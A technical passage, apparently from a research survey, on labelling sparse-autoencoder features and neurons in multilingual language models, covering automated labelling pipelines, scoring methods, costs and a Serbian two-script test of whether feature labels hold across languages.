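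Thresholds need to vary because papers use very different standards for tying a feature to one language. With 15 languages, SAE-LAPE's rule can accept a feature with just over an eighth of its firing in one language, as long as its firing in each of the other 14 is just below half that amount. Tiny Aya's rule requires 60%, but it would accept a feature that fires 60% in Irish and 40% in Welsh, which SAE-LAPE would reject as shared. Once the firing rates exist, recomputing the counts at thresholds such as 40%, 60% and 80% takes seconds. If a language's count drops sharply between two of these thresholds, it isn't worth reporting without the range.

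Script should be counted separately from language, and languages that don't share their script with any other in the comparison, such as Thai or Korean, also need romanised text to separate the two. It is safer to romanise one language at a time and leave the others in their usual scripts, so that the text it is compared with stays the same. A feature that fires on Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, but not on Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, is plausibly tied to Hindi.

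## Labelling neurons and features, by hand and automatically

These tests can tie a feature to Hindi, but they don't show what in Hindi it responds to, which could be a verb ending, a topic or a single letter. To find out, someone has to read text that activates the feature and describe what the examples have in common.

### Labelling by hand

A person labelling a feature usually starts with short excerpts in which it was active, with the active tokens highlighted. They look for something those tokens share, describe it in a few words, and should then check the description on excerpts they haven't seen. It also helps to use vocabulary projection to see which tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia, a public website, has examples and automatic labels for many released SAEs.

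The excerpts often have nothing visible in common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples showed no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

Researchers mostly use hand labels as a comparison for automatic ones. In a July 2024 test by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, one person labelled 35 features while the models labelled 350. The group doesn't say how long the hand labelling took, but an SAE suite with millions of features is far too large to label by hand.

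Hand labelling also needs someone who reads the language. In the Hindi sentence *Rām ne seb khāyā* ("Ram ate an apple"), *ne* marks Ram as the one who did the eating. English has no equivalent word, so someone relying on English translations could not work out what the feature responds to, even after seeing *ne* highlighted in forty excerpts. Labelling a feature that is active in ten languages may take several readers.

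### The automated pipeline

An automated pipeline follows the same steps, with a language model in place of the reader. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented open version.

The first step was to collect examples by running 10 million tokens of text through each model and its SAEs and recording where every feature fired. This sample was too small for many features. In the SAEs with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired.

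Next, a labelling model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, receives about 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the active tokens, lists their activation strengths after each excerpt and contains an instruction to describe the pattern briefly. Forty excerpts gave slightly better labels than ten, and sixty gave no further improvement.

The choice of examples matters because those that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples drawn at random showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and on the name Buffy, and the label based on them was right on 93% of test excerpts, compared with 74% for the first label. But random examples can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food, random examples led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored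 54%, while the strongest examples led to a correct label that scored 89%. On average, drawing examples from every level of activation worked best.

The last step is to score the label on new text. The original method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, does this by simulation. A model uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to write a number for each token.

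### Detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues replace simulation with two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scoring model receives a label and five excerpts and identifies which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. For a feature labelled "feminine nouns in Spanish", the model should select an excerpt containing *El agua está muy fría* in detection. In fuzzing, it should accept the excerpt if *agua* is marked and reject it if *está* is marked.

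Both scores are accuracies, and guessing gives about 0.5. These are the medians, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer unless the table names another:

| Labelling model or person | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A person | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
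| Llama 3.1 70B | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, scored by the 8B model | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 most active neurons per token, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 most active neurons per token, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |

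By these measures, automatic labels are about as good as human ones, and SAE features are much easier to label than neurons. EleutherAI cautions that people don't write labels to maximise these scores, so a label that a person finds useful may score badly.

A score of 0.75 is also easier to reach than it sounds, which helps to reconcile it with the low share of accurate labels that Meng and colleagues found. In detection, the inactive excerpts are a random sample of the corpus, so a scorer can often tell them from the active ones even with a vague label. This is a particular problem for language features. Suppose a feature fires only on Thai words for food, its label is just "Thai text", and 2% of the corpus is Thai. Given 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, a scorer that marks every Thai excerpt as active gets all the active ones and about 98 of the inactive ones right, so the label scores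 99%. If the inactive excerpts were also in Thai, the same label would score 50%. For any feature that seems tied to a language, the inactive excerpts should therefore come from that language.

Fuzzing partly avoids this problem because the wrongly marked tokens come from excerpts in which the feature is active. But the scorer has to be able to notice the wrong marks. When EleutherAI looked at individual cases in its 2024 tests, fuzzing failed badly on the wrongly marked examples.

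Neither test works well for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Paulo and colleagues handle such cases with intervention scoring. They add the feature's direction while the model writes, then measure whether the result makes the label more probable to a scoring model:

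S = average of [ln p(label | steered text) − ln p(label | ordinary text)]

If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.008 after steered text, that pair adds ln 8, or 2.08, to the label's score. Very strong steering could make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to label. The steering strength is therefore adjusted for each feature so that all features change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. SAE features scored higher than random directions, especially in late layers, and many features with poor fuzzing scores did well on this test.

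### What the labels cost

EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features by earlier methods at about $200,000. With its own pipeline, the cost fell to $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,300 using Llama 3.1, at July 2024 prices. The last column applies the price per feature to the 2,359,296 features that Qwen-Scope provides for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | 1.5 million GPT-2 features | Per feature | All Qwen3-8B features |
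|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13.3 cents | about $315,000 |
| 2024 pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents | about $13,400 |
| 2024 pipeline, Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.087 cents | about $2,000 |

Most of the reduction in token use comes from the scoring step. Simulating five examples takes about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing takes 778 and 12. Writing the label takes 963 prompt tokens and 30 output tokens.

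The low prices seem to include very little scoring, however. With Claude, one labelling call per feature costs $3,400 per million features, and one scoring call per feature adds $2,540. For 1.5 million features, the total is about $8,900, close to the quoted $8,500. But one scoring call tests a label on only five excerpts, and EleutherAI used 70 excerpts per label, or 14 calls, in its own experiments. At that rate, detection scores for all the Qwen3-8B features would cost about $84,000 with Claude, or $4,100 with GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model in its comparison. It makes more sense to label every feature and score a random sample, since scoring 2,000 labels with 14 calls each costs about $70 with Claude.

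Because model prices change quickly, the token counts are more useful than the 2024 totals. The cost of labelling N features is

cost = N × (963 × p + 30 × q) / 1,000,000

where p and q are the prices in dollars per million input and output tokens. For Qwen3-8B, this means about 2.3 billion input tokens and 71 million output tokens. A model priced at $1 and $5 would label all the features for about $2,600. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, the cost would rise to about $14,400. That may not be worth paying for. Paulo and colleagues found no significant improvement from step-by-step reasoning, though they tested this only with Llama 3.1 70B, and newer models may benefit more.

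Running an open model avoids per-token fees but takes time. A compressed Llama 3 70B on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, took 3.1 seconds per label. At that speed, labelling all the Qwen3-8B features would take about 86 days, so a team would need several cards or a smaller selection of features.

Two shortcuts reduce the number of features to label. A simple program can label features that fire on one particular token whatever the context, as many did at layer 2 of the Italian SAEs. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream also have similar features, so Paulo and colleagues suggest labelling only every few layers. Labelling every fourth layer of Qwen3-8B would cut the work to a quarter.

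### Adding promoted tokens, or more than one label

A feature also affects the output, so the labelling prompt could include the tokens it promotes. EleutherAI tried this and found no significant improvement on average. It did help greatly with one feature in a small Pythia model, which fired on function words and punctuation with no apparent pattern but promoted *her*, *she*, *herself* and similar words. The average may understate the benefit, because detection and fuzzing only test whether a label predicts where a feature fires. A correct label such as "promotes feminine pronouns" therefore scores low.

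A polysemantic unit needs more than one label because it responds to several unrelated patterns. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues collect 1,000 strongly activating excerpts per unit, sort them into five clusters by similarity of meaning, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. To score a label, they generate text that fits it and calculate how often this text activates the unit more than a control text does, with 0.5 being chance level.

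| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single label, OpenAI's 2023 method | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-centric labels | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The output-centric labels, from a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, take account of how a unit affects the model's output. They did slightly better than PRISM on the Gemma Scope features but clearly worse than PRISM's best label on the Llama neurons.

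The best-of-five row favours PRISM, because five attempts are more likely than one to include a good label. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. It is fairer to compare PRISM's average of 0.65 with the 0.64 scored by a single label from OpenAI's method, which suggests PRISM's labels are no more accurate. PRISM's advantage is that at least one of its five labels usually fits well.

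Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features, the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues found. Their average scores support this only weakly outside GPT-2 XL, since the Llama neurons, like the SAE features, score close to chance. The method may also put SAE features at a disadvantage because it selects excerpts by average activation over 512 tokens, and a feature that fires strongly on one word has a low average.

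*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also gives each neuron several labels but then revises them. One model call writes a broad description, another splits it into single conditions, and a clustering step merges duplicates. Another model then rewrites each label about five times, given the scores of its earlier attempts. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51 at layer 5.

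Llama-3.1-8B neurons had about five labels each, so revising each label five times for all 458,000 neurons would take over 11 million rounds of rewriting and scoring. The method is therefore more suitable for a few hundred neurons that a language test has already identified. The same is true of SAGE, an agentic labeller for SAE features that repeatedly proposes a label, tests it and refines it. The describer from the research lab Transluce needs less compute and scales to large networks, but it gives each neuron only one description.

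### Labels without example texts

All these methods need a corpus, and each new SAE requires collecting examples again. Meng and colleagues avoid this by training a model to write the label from a feature's direction. They add the direction to the model's internal state at one layer while it processes a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". They train the later layers to complete the prompt with the feature's label. After training, labelling a new feature takes only this short prompt and at most 15 tokens of output.

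The training labels come from Neuronpedia. Many of them are poor, so another model filters them first. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 filtered labels for layer 16. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 56% of features it had not seen, compared with under 2% for the same model before this training. Without further training, it reached 64% to 66% agreement on typical features from a narrower SAE at the same layer.

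These figures apply only to features that passed the filter, and most don't. At layer 31, too few passed to make a training set of 24,000, so at most about a tenth of the SAE's features passed. The method still labels the rest, with no warning that they may have no clear meaning. The standard of agreement is also loose, because a label counts as a match even if it is broader or narrower than the reference. For example, "verbs" would match "Tamil verb endings".

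For language features, the drop in later layers is a bigger concern. With 24,000 training labels, agreement on typical features fell from 51% at layer 16 to 27% at layer 53. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because the model has fewer layers left to process the direction. But Andrylie and colleagues found most language-specific features in the middle to late layers, so the method may be weakest in the layers that matter most for a multilingual study.

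### Starting from annotated text

The methods so far start from a unit and look for a description. A researcher can also start from a description, such as "past tense", and use annotated text to find the units that match it. This works only for concepts that someone has annotated, but the label has a definite meaning from the outset.

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. Each phenomenon has 50 pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one with the phenomenon and one without. "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse" to remove the linking verb. People wrote the first five pairs for each phenomenon, language models expanded them to 50, and volunteers edited and reviewed the results.

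They then looked for SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that switch on and off with the phenomenon, using two probabilities:

PS = P(on with the phenomenon, given off without it)

PN = P(off without the phenomenon, given on with it)

Suppose a feature is off in 45 of the 50 edited sentences and on in 44 of the originals, and 40 pairs show both. PS is then 40/45, or 0.89, and PN is 40/44, or 0.91. Their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low, is 0.90. GPT-4o checks whether each of the ten features with the highest means represents the phenomenon.

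Three linguists checked 290 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 279, or 96%. They rejected ten features that GPT-4o had accepted and accepted one that it had rejected. By these counts, they were stricter than the model, although Jing and colleagues describe them as more lenient.

The sentence pairs are less reliable. The guidelines require both sentences to be grammatical, but one published pair turns "He was able to stabilize the situation" into "He was able to stable the situation". A feature that responds to grammatical errors would also distinguish these two sentences, and would look like a verb-suffix feature with its sign reversed. A fluent reader can easily fix such errors, which is another reason to have a fluent reader for every language. Adding a language at the scale of the Chinese set would require writing 230 pairs by hand and reviewing 2,300. Adding 60 languages would require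 reviewing 138,000.

Machine translation makes annotation much cheaper but somewhat less accurate. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) took 200 word senses from WordNet, an English dictionary database that lists each word's meanings separately. For each sense, they used 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and machine-translated them all into the study's other languages. They then scored every feed-forward neuron of the multilingual model BLOOM on every sense in every language.

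The score is average precision. The sentences are ranked by the neuron's highest activation in each. For each correct sentence, precision is the share of correct sentences among those from the top of the ranking down to that one, and the score is the average of these shares. If the only two sentences about earthquakes rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. In the version of BLOOM with 560 million weights, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a sense, compared with well under 1% expected by chance. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24, which fits the hypothesis that languages share the model's middle layers.

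The scores don't establish that a neuron represents a sense rather than a word. The list includes *march* as a kind of walking and *March* as the month. The negative sentences for each sense are chosen at random from those for the other senses, so few contain the same word with another meaning. An English neuron that responds to the word *march* could score well on both. Spanish uses different words for the two senses, *marcha* and *marzo*, so comparing languages helps expose such neurons. But if the translation program chose the wrong word, the sentence would keep its original annotation, and the score would be wrong.

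### Choices that matter with many languages

None of these scores is broken down by the language of the text, and several of the methods used mainly English material. PRISM's examples, for instance, come from the English part of a web corpus. Anyone labelling a multilingual model therefore has to make several decisions with little evidence.

Examples drawn in proportion to the corpus will usually be in its largest language. Suppose a feature for plurals fires on 2% of tokens in both English and Tamil, and the corpus has 400 times as much English. A random sample of 40 of the feature's examples will include an average of 0.1 in Tamil, so the label will probably be "English plural nouns". It is better to take the same number of examples from each language in which the feature is active. With PRISM, it would also help to check that the clusters reflect different meanings and not just different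 languages.

Rare languages also need a larger initial sample. If 0.1% of a 10-million-token sample is Tamil, a feature that fires on 1% of Tamil tokens has only 100 occurrences. Excerpts with a fixed number of tokens can be too short in some scripts. At the rates found in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, 32 tokens are about two thirds of a sentence in Latin script but less than a tenth of one in the Myanmar script, which is far too little to identify a grammatical pattern. Cutting excerpts by sentence avoids this.

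English labels are easier to search and compare, but labelling Hindi *ne* as "of" or "by" would be misleading. A label can instead name the word's function in English and quote the word in its own script, with a transliteration. For Chinese, Jing and colleagues wrote the descriptions in Chinese and added English equivalents where they helped, such as "-ness/-ity" for the suffix 性.

The labelling and scoring models must also read the language well. When Paulo and colleagues kept the same labels but replaced the 70B scorer with the 8B one, the fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. A low score for Burmese features could likewise mean that the scorer reads Burmese badly, even if the labels are good. To check, a Burmese reader can mark a known pattern, such as plural nouns, in a few dozen sentences. If the labelling model can't name the pattern from these examples, or the scoring model can't recognise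 it when given the right label, the pair isn't ready to label and score the features.

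## Checking whether a label holds in other languages and scripts

A feature's label usually comes from a few dozen excerpts, often mostly in English. But a label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't mention a language, so readers will probably assume that the feature responds to Olympic athletes in every language. Checking this requires texts with the same meaning in several languages. Ordinary translations are awkward to test with because they change the words, the grammar and often the script all at once.

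Serbian allows a cleaner test because it is written in two alphabets. Fixed rules convert Cyrillic to Latin letters, changing only the script, so *Вода је хладна* ("the water is cold") becomes *Voda je hladna*. Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses this conversion to test feature labels.

### Building the test sentences

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, about 100 each from news, educational and travel texts. FLORES+ includes professional translations into Russian and Cyrillic Serbian, and a program converted the Serbian text to Latin letters. Each sentence therefore exists in English, Russian, Cyrillic Serbian and Latin Serbian.

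In every variant, each sentence also has a paraphrase and a random partner. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. The random partner, an unrelated sentence of nearly the same length, shows how often a feature fires for reasons other than meaning. That makes 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts, or about 135,000 tokens, which take very little compute to process.

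Every paraphrase had passed an automatic check for similar meaning, but native speakers still found many errors. Karne paid two people per language $125 to $200 each to judge 200 pairs, for a total of $750 to $1,200. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases and 90.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed only a few words. Even so, 74 of the 88 Serbian corrections fixed an error of meaning, so about a quarter of all the Serbian paraphrases had such an error. That share is uncertain, because the two Serbian speakers agreed on only 77% of the pairs they both judged. The main Serbian results use the professional translations, so they don't depend on these paraphrases.

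### How much the active features overlap

The first experiment compares whole sets of features. Karne ran each text through Gemma-3-27B, took the residual stream at the last token, and recorded which features of the Gemma Scope 2 SAE were active there. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and Karne repeated this at all 62 layers. The Jaccard index then measures how much two texts' sets, A and B, have in common:

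J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator is the number of features active on both texts, and the denominator is the number active on at least one. If a sentence activates features 1 to 5 in Cyrillic and features 2 to 6 in Latin letters, four of the six features are shared, so the index is 0.67. The index is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share no features.

At layer 31, about 22 features were active per text. The last column shows how many features two sets of that size would share at each level of overlap:

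| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap | Shared out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English and its paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

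Texts that share only their meaning have three times the overlap of unrelated texts. Their overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which fits the hypothesis that the middle layers are shared. Changing the script reduces overlap less than rewording the sentence does. The Cyrillic sentences take more tokens, 45.0 on average against 39.5, but the difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

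The same order appeared with wider SAEs, with SAEs that had more active features per token, and in smaller Gemma models. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, but the overlap between the two scripts was only 0.48, so the mild effect of script may be partly specific to Gemma models.

Verma and colleagues found low overlap between scripts, which is compatible with these results because they compared only units tied to a language. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 22 features, two of which are specific to Serbian, and changing the script replaces only those two. The two versions then share 20 of the 24 features active in either, an overlap of 0.83, but none of the language-specific ones.

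The texts also differ. Serbian speakers write in Latin letters themselves, whereas Verma and colleagues romanised their texts with a program, which produces spellings that a model has rarely seen. Karne also read only the last token, which in these sentences is usually a full stop, the same character in both scripts, so the overlap on the words themselves could well be lower.

### The miss rate

The second experiment tests single features. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Since those two texts share only their meaning, such a feature probably responds to content. Karne then looked up its label on Neuronpedia, which had labels for four layers, and used a language model to discard labels about form, such as "Cyrillic characters". A feature with a content label should also fire on the Serbian versions of the sentence. The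 miss rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't:

miss rate = (pairs of feature and sentence in which the feature stays off) / (all selected pairs)

If a feature for musical instruments fires on ten sentences in English and Russian but on only seven of them in Serbian, it misses three in ten in Serbian. In a real example, feature 4327 at layer 40, which Neuronpedia labels "Olympic athletes", misses a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel. It fires on the sentence in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian in Cyrillic script.

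| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 |

The features become more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian in deeper layers. At layer 53, the Serbian miss rate is four times the English rate, which is the figure Karne emphasises, but only twice the Russian rate. The scripts are indistinguishable at layer 16, but by layer 53 the ratio between them is clearly above 1 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Gemma-3-12B gave similar results. In Gemma-3-1B, the Serbian miss rate reached 53.8% at layer 22, compared with 5.9% for English paraphrases.

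Karne suggests that the features work best in the forms the model saw most in training. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of pages in Common Crawl and Serbian for under 0.3%, and a 2016 estimate put Latin letters at about 70% of Serbian usage. The miss rates follow that order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause. The late appearance of the script gap also fits an earlier finding, cited in *The Latin Substrate*, that middle layers can briefly represent text in romanised form before the model produces the target script.

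### How seriously to take the gap

The selection rule probably exaggerates the difference between Serbian and the other two languages. A feature entered the test only if it fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence. If its activation was only just above the threshold, a second version in the same language had a good chance of activating it too, but Serbian had no such advantage. Karne therefore treats the gaps as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used in the selection.

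But these are upper bounds for Serbian, and results could be worse for other languages. Serbian and Russian are both Slavic, so a feature that fires in Russian is more likely to fire in Serbian than in Tamil or Yoruba.

Some misses also occur on sentences that don't contain the labelled concept, so they don't show that the feature failed to recognise it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "news and politics" had fired in English and Russian on a sentence about suspected bird flu in Croatia and Denmark. In such cases the label was already a poor explanation of why the feature fired in English.

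Counting only sentences that contain the concept would lower the Serbian miss rate at layer 53 from 30% to about 20%, if the concept was present in 58% of the misses and in every sentence where the feature fired. If the concept was missing equally often from both groups, the rate would stay at 30%. Nobody has checked the Serbian sentences where the feature fired, or the English misses, so it is also unclear how much the gap between the languages would change.

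The test is also weaker evidence about the wording of the labels than the paper's title suggests. It mainly measures whether a feature behaves consistently across languages. Karne used the labels only to decide which features to keep, and keeping all the features gave similar miss rates from layer 31 onwards, though a lower one at layer 16 (14.8% instead of 21.3% for Cyrillic). Researchers can therefore run the test before they pay for any labels.

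Two more things could make the misses less serious. A feature might fire on the Cyrillic word for "skier" but be off again by the full stop, and a monitor that checks every token would still detect the activation. Or a related feature might fire in its place. This happens within English too, and researchers call it feature absorption. A feature for mathematics can stay off when a more specific one for algebra is on, because the SAE then activates one fewer feature.

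In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated how common misses are within English. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate it and asked for ten similar texts. On average, 92–94% of these texts activated the feature in SAEs with 65,000 features, and 85–87% did in SAEs with a million. The remaining 6–15% were misses, close to Karne's 7–15% for English paraphrases. Badly written texts don't explain all the misses, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

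### Why a high label score isn't enough

A good detection or fuzzing score does not guarantee that a label holds in other languages. A feature can score well without representing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized models and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. In the smallest, with 70 million, the scores differed more.

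The scores do measure something, since fuzzing scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network with fixed vectors still preserves a lot of information about its input, so an SAE can find features that fire on one word, such as "papers" or "small", and are easy to label correctly. The researchers could tell trained and random networks apart by counting how many different tokens activated a feature. Features in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

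A feature that fires only on the English word "papers" can score very well and never fire in Serbian. Karne's selection rule removes most features of this kind, since they would not fire in Russian. It could still keep a feature that responds to full stops, which would fire at the end of nearly every sentence in any language. The random partners are there to catch such features. The selected features stayed off on about 95% of unrelated sentences at layers 40 and 53, but on only about 77% at layer 16. Some of the layer 16 features evidently fire on a great deal of text, which makes their low miss rates less impressive.

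Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Labels for SAEs with such restrictions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the directions in that version could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with over 2,000 dimensions. In their test on artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequently active, although the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. This is more worrying for small languages, because features for a rarely seen language would be among the infrequent ones.

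A single feature's score is also very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and below 0.5 is poor. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the reliability of detection was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. The reliability of fuzzing never exceeded 0.35, whatever they changed. These values may be low partly because most features had similar scores, which lowers this measure even when the noise is modest. Still, if one feature's label scores 0.8 on English text and 0.6 on Serbian, the difference may be due to chance alone, although averages over many features are much steadier.

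Translation would immediately expose some wrong labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Scoring a label in several ways makes such errors easier to find. The checks in *FADE* (2025) include how reliably a feature responds to the concept and whether it also fires on other material.

Even a correct label may apply to more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared their exact label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Some of this overlap is harmless, since those 101 were spread over 18 places in two models, and different layers may well have features for the same thing. But if the label holds in Serbian for one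 "plural nouns" feature, it may not hold for another. A test result therefore applies only to the feature tested, identified by its number and layer.

### Running the test in a new language

The Serbian procedure adapts easily to another language, such as Tamil, and Karne has released the English and Russian texts. A version that avoids its main weaknesses would go as follows:

1. Take the same 300 sentences in Tamil from FLORES+, which covers more than 200 language varieties. If people also write the language in a second script, add that version and have a speaker confirm that it looks natural.
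2. Select features that fire on the English original and the Russian paraphrase but rarely fire on the random partners.
3. Compute miss rates for the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the Tamil sentence. Do this once for the last token and once counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the sentence. The second count needs its own comparison with the random partners, because longer texts give a feature more chances to fire by accident.
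4. Repeat the selection with English and Tamil, and test on Russian. If Russian now has the higher miss rate, much of the first gap came from the selection rule.
5. Ask a Tamil speaker to read a random sample of hits and misses and mark whether the labelled concept is present.

It also helps to report results for the most active features separately. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the features that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an average over all features can make the results look too good.

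The sample size should be counted in features. At layer 53, Karne had 1,392 pairs of feature and sentence, but they came from only 555 features, and results for the same feature tend to agree. The published interval for Cyrillic, 30.7% to 38.6%, is about as wide as one would expect from 555 independent observations. For n features and a miss rate p, the margin of error is therefore roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

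For a miss rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 features and 5 points with 300. Karne's 300 sentences yielded between 287 and 796 usable features per layer, which is enough to compare languages.

Testing on FLORES+ isn't enough to approve a particular feature, because each feature appeared with only about three sentences on average. FLORES+ also has few sentences about deception or violence, topics a safety monitor would look for. Anyone who plans to rely on one feature needs perhaps 100 sentences about its concept in the target language. Thirty would be too few, because a feature could fire on all of them and still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

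Human labour for the general test is cheap because the Tamil translations already exist. At Karne's rates, one speaker would charge $125 to $200 to read 200 hits and misses. Adding a second speaker would double the cost and show how far the judgements can be trusted. For a single feature, professional translation of 100 sentences of 20 words would cost about $300 at 15 cents a word. Machine translation corrected by a speaker could cost less, but the Serbian paraphrases show that the speaker may have to correct nearly a third of the sentences.

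If the miss rate is high, the easiest remedy is to add the results to the label, so that "Olympic athletes" comes with a list of the languages and scripts tested and the feature's miss rate in each.

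## Checking by intervention what a language feature does

A label may be accurate in every language and still be a poor guide to what the feature contributes to the output. For example, a feature that fires on all Thai text may only detect that the text is Thai, while later layers do not use it or get the same information elsewhere. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this point about labels written from a feature's strongest examples, which can describe when the feature fires without describing its effects. The direct way to find those effects is to change the feature and see how the output changes.

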